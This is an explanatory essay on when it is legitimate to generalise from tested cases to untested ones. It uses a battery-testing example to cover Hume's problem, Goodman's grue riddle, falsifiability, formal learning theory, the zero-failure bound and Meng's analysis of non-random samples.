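# When it is legitimate to generalise from tested cases to untested ones

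## What is claimed when observed cases are taken to speak for others

To generalise is to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. A pollster interviews two thousand voters and reports on the whole country. A company tries a drug on some patients, and doctors then prescribe it to others. Philosophers call these steps inductive inferences. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* explains that the term covers predictions about the next case as well as general statements about every case.

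The simplest inductive generalisation, called enumerative induction, has the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B". Norton (2002) argues in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* that science could not do without it. People knew that salting preserves food long before they knew of the micro-organisms that salt destroys. Physicists assign every electron the same charge because every reliable measurement has found the same value.

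The form's one great weakness is that it contains no measure of how strongly the observed cases support the conclusion. A single instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while thousands without an exception sometimes give it very little support. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that whoever could explain this difference would have solved the problem of induction. Norton quotes the passage at length in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*.

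### One test, four conclusions

Suppose a manufacturer takes 1,000 batteries from a batch of 50,000 and runs each one at temperatures from 0 to 40 °C. None fails. Someone might conclude any of the following:

- the other 49,000 batteries in the batch would pass the same test;
- batteries from this batch will also work at 60 °C;
- another maker's batteries will work from 0 to 40 °C;
- all batteries ever made, past and future, work.

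The same test result stands behind all four, and they are very different claims. A few terms help to keep them apart.

The *population* is the whole set of cases that a claim is about, and the *sample* is the set of cases observed. For the conclusion about the rest of the batch, the population is the 50,000 batteries and the sample is the 1,000 tested. It is a *random sample* if the manufacturer drew it so that every battery in the batch had a known, non-zero chance of selection, for instance by numbering them all and drawing lots. The nearest 1,000 on a pallet would not be a random sample, and they may all have left the production line in the same hour, before a machine drifted out of adjustment. Either procedure could produce the same record (1,000 tested, none failed), so a reader also needs to know how the batteries were chosen.

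The *observed region* is the range or kinds of cases that the data cover. Here it covers temperatures from 0 to 40 °C and one maker's product under one sort of load. *Extrapolation* is an inference to cases outside that region, such as the conclusion about 60 °C. A test at 60 °C would help, as would some knowledge of what heat does to the materials inside the battery. A larger sample of the same kind would not help much, since even a million batteries tested at 40 °C or below include none tested at 60 °C.

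The *target* is whatever cases, population or setting someone wants to apply the result to. When the target is another maker's batteries, the product differs from the one tested, though the temperatures are the same. The 1,000 successes may well be relevant if both firms use the same design and materials, but testing at only one firm, however extensive, won't show whether they do.

The group of all batteries ever made includes those from factories that nobody has built yet, so no one could draw a random sample from all of it. Anyone who has owned a torch also knows that the claim is false, but nothing in the 1,000 test results counts against it.

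Testing every case would avoid the difficulty. Logicians call this perfect induction, though it is really a deduction. If we check each of the known planets and find that it moves round the sun from west to east, it follows that all the known planets do. The method is useless for batteries if the test runs them flat, because the manufacturer would have none left to sell. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, whom Norton also quotes, argued that a survey of only some cases may miss an exception, while a survey of all of them is impossible because they are infinite. His second objection doesn't apply to a batch of 50,000, but it does apply to a claim about batteries of every time and place, if there is no limit to how many there will be.

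### Hume's problem

Sextus showed that a generalisation can fail, but this is not a serious objection if failures are rare enough to tolerate. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised a harder question in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He asked what reasoning, if any, takes us from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Hume's example is bread. The bread I ate yesterday nourished me, but strictly I have learned only about that bread on that day. I can see its colour and feel its texture, but I cannot see what makes it nourishing. Still, I expect another loaf that looks similar to nourish me too. He points out that "such objects have always had this effect" and "similar objects will have this effect" are different propositions, and he asks what connects them. The connection has to be an assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which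 later writers call the uniformity of nature.

Hume thinks logic cannot prove the assumption. Nobody can deny what logic proves without contradiction, but we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. He imagines something falling from the clouds that is like snow in every other respect but tastes of salt or burns like fire. As far as anyone knows, this doesn't happen, but the idea is perfectly intelligible. We can also suppose without contradiction that a battery looks exactly like the other 1,000 but is dead.

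Defending the assumption by experience, on the grounds that it has served us well so far, is circular. The argument moves from the assumption's past successes to its future ones, which is a step from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that step is what is in dispute. In *The Problem of Induction*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon shows how little such an argument achieves by imagining a crystal gazer who defends his method in the same way. Asked whether crystal gazing is reliable, the gazer looks into his ball and announces that it will be. He then asks why he may not use his method to vouch for itself if scientists may do so with theirs.

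Hume recognises no third kind of reasoning, so he concludes that the step from observed to unobserved cases does not rest on reasoning. Adding more cases does not help on its own. He notes that eggs look very alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same, and we become confident only after long experience. But he asks what argument could draw a conclusion from a hundred cases that it could not draw from one, if the hundredth is just like the first. Statisticians can answer that, in a random sample, a long run of successes would be improbable if failures were common. But this answer depends on how the sample was drawn, so it also needs a premise that the successes themselves do not supply.

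Salmon illustrates the missing assumption with an urn. Someone draws balls from it and finds that all the black ones drawn taste of licorice. It does not follow that every black ball in the urn does, since somebody may have dropped in a black marble. The conclusion does follow with certainty if we add the premise that any two balls in this urn of the same colour have the same flavour. But that premise already covers the balls that nobody has tasted, so we need a reason to believe it. The same is true of the batteries. If we add the premise that any two batteries in this batch perform alike from 0 to 40 °C, even one successful test would be enough, but the manufacturer's case would then be exactly as strong as the case for that premise.

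Hume did not tell people to stop generalising, and wrote, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point." Scholars still dispute whether he meant that inductive conclusions lack justification or only that we do not reach them by reasoning. Henderson sets out both readings and notes that most of Hume's readers through history have taken him for a sceptic.

The argument doesn't help to choose between the four conclusions about the batteries, because it applies equally to all of them. Yet a sensible buyer would bet on the conclusion about the rest of a randomly sampled batch and not on the one about all batteries ever made. So the difference between good and bad generalisations must depend on something more specific than the assumption that nature is uniform.

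### Goodman's riddle

The uniformity principle is too vague to use. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, and the principle gives no way to tell which regularities we should expect to continue. For example, a woman may have been under 40 on every birthday so far. Henderson uses a case of this kind to show that an unbroken pattern need not be a reason to expect another instance.

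The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this question its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with an invented word. Fix some future time *t*. A thing is *grue* if either

1. someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or
2. nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

Suppose every emerald examined so far was green. All of them were examined before *t*, so they were all grue as well. Enumerative induction then licenses two conclusions from the same stones, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. An emerald first dug up after *t* will be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second.

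A grue emerald does not have to change colour at time *t*, though people often suppose it does. Timothy Chow, who has collected Goodman's wordings, quotes a later note in which Goodman corrects this misunderstanding. If all emeralds were grue, the green ones would be those that people happened to examine before *t*.

The obvious protest is that "grue" is a rigged word, with a date hidden in its definition. Goodman's reply was to define a partner, *bleen*, which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", and the date would then appear in our word. His own solution was that we should carry forward the words with the better record of past use in successful predictions. This describes what people do fairly well. It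 seems less good as a reason to think that the next emerald will be green. (Learning theorists have proposed another answer, which compares methods by how often they may have to retract a conclusion.)

The grue pattern also turns up in ordinary testing. The 1,000 battery results fit "these batteries work at every temperature" and "these batteries work up to 40 °C and fail above it" equally well, and the second hypothesis is a perfectly reasonable one. Xenon, a gas, had failed to react in every test before 23 March 1962, when the chemist Neil Bartlett combined it with platinum hexafluoride and got a compound. Until then, the evidence had fitted both "xenon never reacts" and the grue-like "xenon does not react in tests before 23 March 1962 but does in some later ones". The second statement looks silly, but it turned out to be true because of the reagent Bartlett used, not because of the date.

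So the data alone do not determine what to project. We also need to know which differences between the old cases and the new ones matter. The date on which a person first looks at an emerald almost certainly does not matter, because the stone's colour comes from the composition of the crystal. That is a good reason to prefer green, but it relies on knowledge about minerals that the list of examined emeralds does not contain.

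### What "legitimate" can mean after Hume

If Hume is right, no generalisation beyond the observed cases is legitimate in the sense that the observations alone guarantee it or even make it likely. A generalisation can still be legitimate in a weaker sense, if it is warranted given a stated assumption that has support of its own. Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability whom Henderson cites, holds a view of this type, on which inductive reasoning can be sound once it has suitable premises, one of which will always be empirical.

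One objection is that nothing has improved, because the support for the assumption will itself consist of generalisations from experience. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha think that Hume wrongly moved from the claim that every inductive inference presupposes something to the claim that there is one thing they all presuppose. If the presuppositions differ, the justification need not be circular. It runs back along a chain, from the batteries to the chemistry of the cells, and from there to the experiments behind the chemistry. Sober thinks that an endless chain still does not answer the sceptic, while Okasha suggests that it may be less bad than a circle. For anyone who has to judge an actual inference, the chain is clearly better because it has separate links that can be checked.

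Philosophers have responded to Hume's problem in several ways. Hume himself appealed to custom or habit, saying that after seeing flame and heat together many times, we cannot help expecting heat from the next flame. Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, agreed that induction has no justification but claimed that science does not use it, since scientists propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them. Critics reply that many conflicting conjectures are unrefuted at any moment, and an engineer still has to choose which to rely on. Philosophers who use probability give a hypothesis a *prior*, its probability before the evidence in question, and calculate how the evidence should change that probability. Norton argues that no universal rule licenses inductive inferences and that particular facts about the subject matter warrant each one.

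Others try to weaken the demand for a justification of induction. P. F. Strawson compared asking whether induction as a whole is reasonable to asking whether the legal system as a whole is legal. Hans Reichenbach argued pragmatically that if a stable long-run frequency exists, projecting the observed frequency will eventually find it. But that may take too long for the battery maker, who has to decide this week.

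None of these has won general agreement, and a person judging a particular inference does not need to wait for a winner. The probabilistic and the local-fact accounts, which differ a good deal as philosophy, both require the extra assumption to be out in the open, in the prior and the model or in the facts about the subject. Once it is there, the questions to put to any generalisation come in a natural order:

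1. What exactly is the claim, and what is its target? "These batteries are reliable" could mean any of the four conclusions above.
2. What does the sample support about the population it came from? This depends on how the cases got into the sample as well as on how many there are.
3. If the target goes beyond that population or outside the observed region, what further assumption does the step need? For use at 60 °C, it is that nothing which matters inside the battery changes between 40 and 60 °C.
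4. What supports that assumption, apart from the results it is supposed to extend, and can anyone test it? Here somebody can, with a few batteries and an oven.

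## Stating a general claim so that evidence can count for or against it

More careful wording can fix a vague claim such as "these batteries are reliable". But even a precise claim may be impossible to prove or to disprove with any finite number of observations. The claim's logical form determines whether either problem applies, so we can check for both before collecting data.

A claim is *verifiable* if, when it is true, some finite set of observations would show that it is true. It is *refutable* if, when it is false, some finite set of observations would show that it is false. Evidence that establishes a claim also refutes its negation, so a claim is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable.

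| Form | Example | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded universal | Every ball in this urn is black | Yes | Yes |
| Unrestricted universal | All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| Existential | There is a white raven | Yes | No |
| Mixed | Every metal has a melting point | No | No |
| Limiting frequency | Half of all tosses land heads | No | No |

### Urns, ravens, metals and coins

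If the urn holds 40 balls, anyone can settle the claim that they are all black by taking them out. One white ball refutes it and 40 black ones verify it, so nobody needs more than 40 draws. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, report a general result of this kind. If each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, and the evidence is certain to settle a claim eventually, then some fixed number of observations is enough to settle it, whatever the outcomes.

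There is no such deadline for "all ravens are black". Together with "this bird is a raven" it entails "this bird is black", so one white raven contradicts it. But no number of black ravens entails it, because the next one may be white. (Whether black ravens can at least make it probable is a separate question.)

Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. He held that a hypothesis is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that it could conflict with some possible observation. The philosopher Deborah Mayo notes in Error Statistics' *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that Popper's chief examples of unfalsifiable theories were those of Marx, Freud and Adler, whose supporters could find confirmations everywhere.

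Popper's condition is weaker than refutability as defined above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates the difference with the claim "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". The claim is falsifiable because it conflicts with a possible observation, a white first raven. But if every raven is black, the claim is false and no finite set of observations will show that it is false.

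Even the plain claim that all ravens are black is refutable only on the assumption that someone eventually observes any exceptions, because a white raven might live and die where nobody looks. Learning theorists avoid this problem by taking the claim to cover only the ravens that anyone will ever observe.

The reverse is true of "there is a white raven". One sighting verifies it, but a century of seeing only black ravens does not refute it, so someone who makes a claim of this form can always ask for more time to look.

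"Every metal has a melting point" combines the two forms, since it means that for every metal *there is* a temperature at which it melts. A sample that is still solid at 3,000 °C does not refute the claim, because "there is" sets no upper limit on the temperature. Tungsten, for example, melts a little above 3,400 °C. Successful meltings do not verify the claim either if "every" covers an unlimited number of possible alloys. We could verify it for a finite list of metals by melting every one. If the claim also set a top temperature, as in "every metal melts below 4,000 °C at normal pressure", one sample still solid at that temperature and pressure would refute it.

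The coin claim needs interpreting, because an endless series of tosses has no half. It is usually taken to mean that the share of heads has a limit of 1/2: for any margin, however small, the share eventually stays within that margin of 1/2. A run of 1,000 heads at the start doesn't contradict this. If the next million tosses divide evenly, the share of heads falls to 50.05 per cent.

### Popper's treatment of probability

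Statements about probability are everywhere in science, so Popper could hardly dismiss them as unscientific. His answer was that scientists use them as if they were refutable, through "a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out" (quoted in Genin 2022, *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*). Popper also required the improbable result to be reproducible, so a single freak result was not enough.

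He admitted that it was unclear where "highly improbable" begins, and low probability alone cannot be the test. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^1000, so a rule based only on low probability would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair whatever sequence came up.

Statisticians instead choose in advance a set of results that would lead them to reject the hypothesis. They might toss the coin 100 times and reject fairness if there are fewer than 40 heads or more than 60, which a fair coin produces about 3.5 per cent of the time. The choice of set is still partly arbitrary. One statistician may look only for too many heads and another only for too few, so they can disagree about the same tosses. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed choosing the set that is most likely to reject the hypothesis if it is false. But Genin points out that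 there is usually no set that is best against every alternative. For example, a test that is good at detecting a bias towards heads is bad at detecting one towards tails.

Genin thinks we should first ask which statistical hypotheses are refutable at all, and suggests a weaker standard for them. However small a chance of error we choose, there must be a way of testing that

1. never has more than that chance of rejecting the hypothesis if it is true, at any sample size, and
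2. has a chance of rejecting it that approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows, if it is false.

The claim "This coin is exactly fair" meets the standard. A coin with a 60 per cent chance of landing heads fails the 100-toss test only about 46 per cent of the time, but it would almost always fail a 1,000-toss test with the same false-alarm rate.

Genin and Kelly (2017) showed in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that the claim that a coin is exactly fair is still not verifiable, even in this weaker sense. For any number of tosses, there is a bias so slight that the results would look much like those of a fair coin. Popper's asymmetry therefore applies to chances as well as certainties. "This coin is exactly fair" is like the claim that all ravens are black, and "this coin is biased" is like the claim that there is a white one. This assumes that the tosses are independent and that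 the coin's bias stays the same, which have to be checked separately.

### Settling on the truth without knowing it

Strict verification and refutation both end in certainty. *Formal learning theory*, which grew out of work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others in the 1960s, has a less demanding standard. An inquirer receives observations one at a time and after each one uses a fixed rule, called a method, to choose a conjecture. The method succeeds if the inquirer reaches the right conjecture after finitely many observations and never leaves it, even if nobody can tell when this has happened.

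We can draw the raven case as a tree:

```
start --- black --- black --- black --- ...    all ravens are black
  |         |         |         |
white     white     white     white            not all ravens are black
```

If we observe ravens one at a time, without end, "all ravens are black" is true only if every one of them is black, so no finite number of black ravens can prove it. The first white raven proves it false, whatever colour the later birds are.

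After seeing one black raven, a bold inquirer conjectures that all ravens are black. If they are, the conjecture is right from the beginning, and if not, the inquirer corrects it at the first white raven. A sceptical inquirer conjectures only what the observations entail. The sceptic never makes a mistake, but if all ravens are black, the sceptic never concludes that they are.

This argument for boldness does not need Hume's assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and it leaves open the possibility that the next raven may be white. But it offers only weak assurance, because an ornithologist who has seen a million black ravens and settled on the truth cannot know that she has. As the American philosopher William James put it, "no bell tolls" at that moment.

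A claim is *decidable in the limit* if some method succeeds in this way on every sequence of observations that the background assumptions allow, whether the claim is true or false. Every refutable claim qualifies, since the inquirer can conjecture "true" until something refutes it, and so does every verifiable claim, since the inquirer can conjecture "false" until something verifies it. Some claims that are neither refutable nor verifiable also qualify. One of Schulte and Juhl's examples is "there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe". An inquirer with an endless and exhaustive space programme would conjecture "false" until the first discovery, then "true", and "false" again after the fourth.

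Other claims fail to meet even this easier standard. One example is the claim that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, where the evidence is a yearly report from physicists on whether they have discovered a new kind. Schulte and Juhl imagine a demon who controls the discoveries. It supplies new particles until the inquirer conjectures that there are infinitely many kinds, stops until the inquirer changes to "finitely many", and then starts again. Whichever answer the inquirer settles on is wrong, because the discoveries end if it is "infinitely many" and continue forever if it is "finitely many".

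The demon could do this with melting points too. It would keep a metal solid at higher and higher temperatures until the inquirer conjectured that not every metal melts, then melt it and move on to the next. So if there are infinitely many metals and no maximum temperature, "every metal has a melting point" is not decidable in the limit.

Whether an inquirer can settle a claim about a limiting frequency depends on what they already know. If they know that a coin's limiting frequency of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, they will eventually settle on the right value by always conjecturing whichever is closer to the share of heads so far. Popper's rule of keeping a conjecture until the evidence strictly refutes it fails here, because no finite run of tosses refutes either value, and anyone who starts with the wrong one keeps it forever. Popper could avoid this by using his cut-off for improbable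 results, but then strict refutation would no longer be the only reason to change a conjecture.

### Counting changes of mind

An inquirer can succeed in the limit after making almost any bad conjectures early on. For example, they could conjecture "there is a white raven" through the first million black ones, then switch to a sensible method and still succeed. Learning theorists therefore also aim to minimise the maximum number of times the inquirer might have to change conjecture.

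The bold inquirer, who conjectures that all ravens are black, changes their mind at most once, when a white raven appears. Someone who sees only black ravens and conjectures that there is a white one may have to change twice. If black ravens keep coming, they must eventually switch to "all ravens are black", or they will never reach the truth if all ravens are black. A white raven may then appear and force a second change. So an inquirer who wants to change their mind at most once may respond to a run of black ravens with "all are black" or "no opinion yet", but not "there is a white one".

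Counting changes of conjecture also gives an answer to Goodman's riddle, about whether a run of green emeralds supports "all emeralds are green" or "all emeralds are grue". Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some point in the series and blue from then on. Someone who conjectures "all green" changes at most once, at the first blue stone. Someone else sees one green emerald and conjectures that they will be blue from the third onwards. If the third is green, that conjecture is false. If green stones keep coming, this inquirer must eventually move to "all green", and a blue stone may then force a second change. Only conjecturing "all green", or holding no opinion, keeps the maximum at one change.

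Goodman's change of vocabulary doesn't affect this argument, because people who speak of "grue" and "bleen" see the same stones and count the same changes of mind.

But the count does depend on which sequences of stones are listed as possible, and people who describe emeralds as grue may well list different ones. Let the date in the definition of "grue" be the moment when someone examines the hundredth emerald. Suppose the list says that either all emeralds are grue, or they are grue up to some point and bleen from then on. This list includes "all emeralds are green", because a bleen emerald is green if nobody examines it before the hundredth. An inquirer who has seen fifty green emeralds and conjectures that all are green has to change to "all grue" if the hundredth is blue, and change again if a later one is green. An inquirer who conjectures "all grue" after seeing the same fifty emeralds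 has to change at most once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the analysis favours grue in some versions of the riddle. The theory's answer therefore works for someone who already has good reason to think that emeralds might switch colour once but would not switch back. The count also does not give any probability that the next emerald will be green.

### When a test involves more than the claim

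A general claim yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions. A white raven refutes "all ravens are black" only if it really is a raven and nobody has bleached it. A battery that goes dead at 30 °C refutes a claim about its batch only if the thermometer and meter were working and the load was correct. A failed prediction therefore shows that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

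The physicist Pierre Duhem made this objection about physics. The logician W. V. O. Quine extended it to our beliefs as a whole, and argued that we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others.

Popper replied that falsifiability is a matter of logic. The sentence "this raven is white" contradicts "all ravens are black", even if it is hard to establish that a given bird is white. To decide that an actual observation has refuted a theory, scientists also need rules of method, including a rule against explaining away every awkward result. The logical point is correct, but it does little to help someone with a dead battery decide what to blame.

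Testing the auxiliary assumptions separately does help. Mayo describes a case in Error Statistics. Biologists used to hold that all infectious agents contain nucleic acid, the material of genes. But kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea, and some related diseases seemed to spread through a protein alone. Stanley Prusiner, who named such proteins prions, thought at first that he had made a mistake, in effect blaming an auxiliary assumption. But the result persisted, and researchers eventually confirmed it by transmitting disease to animals.

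It is still logically possible that some undetected nucleic acid plays a part, so Quine's point survives. Mayo's answer is that people who go on blocking the refutation for that reason stop themselves from learning more about these diseases. (Scientists do sometimes protect a general statement deliberately and use it as a principle for reading the data, but then they are not testing it.)

### Three ways to rewrite a claim

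Suppose the battery maker wants to replace "our batteries don't fail" with something that evidence can count against.

One option is to narrow the domain, as in "every battery in this batch of 50,000 works from 0 to 40 °C". At most 50,000 tests would verify or refute this claim, but it doesn't cover the next batch or use at 60 °C. Because the test drains the batteries, the maker will in practice test only some of them, which can refute the claim but not verify it. Narrowing also works on existential claims, such as "there is a white raven at the Tower of London", which a visit would easily settle.

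A general claim can also include a rate, such as "at most 1 in 1,000 of the batteries in this batch fails the test". A single failure doesn't refute this claim, as it would the claim that no battery fails, which is probably false. In a batch of 50,000, the rate allows 50 failures, so the 51st would strictly refute it. A random sample can count heavily against the claim after far fewer failures. If the claim is true, the chance of finding ten or more failures among 1,000 batteries drawn at random is less than one in ten million.

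However, a buyer cannot tell from a failure rate which battery will fail. If the claim covers every battery the factory will ever make, with no limit on their number, no count of failures strictly contradicts it. The maker then needs a cut-off for rejecting the claim, of the kind Popper described, and should choose it before seeing the results.

The maker can also keep the claim wide and name the finding that would refute it: "Every battery of this design runs for ten hours at 60 °C. We will withdraw this if one stops sooner in a calibrated oven and the meter passes a check afterwards." This answers Duhem's objection as far as anyone can, because the maker has listed in advance which auxiliary assumptions it may blame for a failure. The claim still cannot be verified, and the maker can no longer add other excuses later. The maker may also withdraw a true claim because of a fault that the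 checks missed. Asking a second laboratory to repeat the failure reduces that risk but takes longer.

Even when a claim is false, the finding named as evidence against it may take a long time to appear. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) illustrates this with a hypothesis about collisions between particles of one kind. A physicist who can choose which collisions occur can test the hypothesis without waiting, perhaps indefinitely, for a relevant one to happen by itself. The battery maker should likewise put some batteries in the oven rather than wait for customers to complain.

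## How much a random sample shows about the population it came from

None of the 1,000 test batteries failed. If the battery maker chose them at random, we can calculate from this result how many defective batteries the batch of 50,000 may contain.

### Random selection and resemblance

A sample can match the population in every respect that researchers check and still differ from it in the one they are studying. Pollsters, for example, check that their respondents have roughly the same mix of ages, sexes and regions as the country. This is worth doing, but they need respondents to match the country in how they will vote, and they cannot check that without already knowing the result.

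Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 batteries are duds. Of all the possible samples of 1,000 batteries, only about one in 26,000 contains no duds. If the maker draws lots to pick a random sample, every possible sample is equally likely, so the chance of getting one with no duds is also about one in 26,000.

This argument only counts samples. It does not assume that the untested batteries resemble the tested ones, which is the kind of assumption Hume thought we could not justify. The argument still requires a fair draw. Hume could ask how we know the draw was fair, but that question is about one procedure, which the maker can control and an inspector can watch.

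Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the soup well, a spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, whatever the size of the pot. Drawing a country's voters at random has much the same effect as stirring, because a person's chance of getting into the sample then doesn't depend on the answer they would give.

A random sample can still be misleading by chance. For example, 1,000 batteries drawn by lot might all come from the same good hour of production. But random selection makes badly misleading samples rare and lets us work out how rare they are.

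### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large population would fail a test. An item drawn at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* items drawn at random all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean sample is. To find the rate at which its probability falls to 5 per cent, we solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

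*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *zero-failure bound* at 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

We can check the rule with *n* = 299, where it gives almost exactly 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of items fail, the chance that 299 in a row pass is 0.99^299, or 4.95 per cent. For 298 items it is just over 5 per cent. So a sample with no failures must contain at least 299 items to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

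Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done a new operation 50 times without a disaster can claim only that the risk is below about 6 per cent.

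The "95 per cent" means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a sample of that size has less than a 5 per cent chance of containing no failures. The probability that this particular batch's failure rate is below the bound also depends on what we thought of the batch before testing it, so it need not be 95 per cent.

For the battery maker, the bound is 3 in 1,000, which is too high to support the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 batteries fail. That claim would need a sample of nearly 3,000 batteries with no failures.

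The rule also gives poor results when people add several bounds together, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism compounds. Say a machine has ten parts and each has passed 300 tests. The bound for each part is 1 per cent, so adding them gives a bound of 10 per cent for the machine. But the machine's failure rate would be that high only if all ten parts were at their limits, and then 3,000 clean tests would be almost impossible. If the parts fail independently, the 3,000 results together limit the sum of the ten rates to about 1 per cent.

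### Why population size hardly matters

The derivation treats the population as so large that removing the sample makes no difference, but for a small population we can calculate the limit exactly. Suppose an inspector draws 100 items at random from 1,000 and finds none defective. The chance that the sample misses every defective item is 900/1,000 if there is one, 900/1,000 × 899/999 if there are two, and so on. It is just over 5 per cent for 28 defective items and about 4.5 per cent for 29, so up to 28 remain possible at 95 per cent confidence. The simple rule gives 30 because it doesn't account for the tenth of the population that the inspector has already checked.

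The same method gives the following limits for a clean random sample of 1,000 batteries:

| Batteries in the population | Most duds still possible | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 0.28% |
| 50,000 | 148 | 0.30% |
| 1 million | about 2,990 | 0.30% |
| 1 billion | about 2.99 million | 0.30% |

Once the population is many times larger than the sample, further growth hardly changes the share. Opinion polls follow the same pattern. The typical error of an average from a simple random sample is

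*S* × √((1 − *f*)/*n*),

where *n* is the sample size, *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample and *S* measures how much the answers vary. The population's size comes in only through *f*. When opinion is evenly divided, a random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points in a city of a million, and the same in a country of a billion. In a town of 2,000 it falls to about 2.2 points, because the poll reaches half of the inhabitants.

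So it is no objection to a random poll that it reached only one voter in a hundred thousand. (An infinite population is another matter, since no lottery can give infinitely many cases an equal chance above zero.)

### What a clean sample leaves open

The number of exceptions that a random sample of a given size could have missed grows with the population, even though their possible share does not. Suppose someone checks 10,000 cases drawn at random from a billion and finds no exception. The upper bound on the share of exceptions, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, so the data are compatible with some 300,000 exceptions in the population.

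A random sample can put an upper limit on the likely rate of exceptions, but only a complete count can show that there are none. If only one of the billion cases is an exception, a sample of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single dud in a batch of 50,000 batteries, the maker would have to test 47,500 of them.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm an exception does. A buyer of torch batteries can accept 3 duds in 1,000, especially if the shop replaces them, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in pacemakers.

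### When the selection is faulty

Faulty selection can make the bound much too optimistic. Suppose the staff who pick the test batteries tend to leave dented ones on the pallet, so that a dud is only a tenth as likely as a good battery to be tested. A sample of 1,000 with no duds then supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent, and nobody could detect the bias from the test results alone.

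Polls have a similar weakness. Even a pollster who draws names at random cannot make people answer, and many large datasets contain only the people who chose to fill in a form. Meng derived a formula for the resulting error:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is again the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. *ρ* is the correlation, across the population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are accurate.

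In a random sample *ρ* is zero on average, and its typical size shrinks as the population grows. This is why population size drops out of the usual calculations. When people select themselves, nothing makes *ρ* shrink in this way. We can then ask how large a random sample would have the same typical error, and the answer is approximately

*n*(effective) = *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*².

Meng applied this to the American presidential election of 2016. He compared the official results with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, and estimated that *ρ* was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. He then supposed that all the polls together had reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With *f* = 0.01, the formula gives 0.0101 × 40,000, or about 400, so the 2.3 million responses would give an estimate no more accurate than one from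 a random sample of about 400 people.

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that about 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters answered, against 1.05 per cent of everyone else. If voters were evenly divided, even this small difference would lead the polls to put Trump on 47.5 per cent. But a pollster who treated the 2.3 million respondents as a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

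The same correlation does proportionally less damage to a smaller sample. In a city of 100,000 voters, a 1 per cent sample is 1,000 people, and the correlation would again make it only as informative as a random sample of about 400. That is a loss of 60 per cent, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for the national sample.

The pollster cannot estimate *ρ* directly from the sample, because everyone in it answered. Meng could estimate it only because the true figures were known after the election. The value might be quite different for another survey or question. Weighting the answers by age or education often helps, but it rarely makes *ρ* as small as random selection would.

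Large non-random datasets can still be useful. Meng compares official records covering 80 per cent of a population with a survey of a random 1 per cent, of whom 60 per cent respond. The records give the better estimate unless their correlation *ρ* is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. The choice therefore depends on how each dataset was collected, and usually on an educated guess about *ρ*.

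### Failure rates of one in a billion hours

For some equipment, even a tiny failure rate is too high. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for passenger aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

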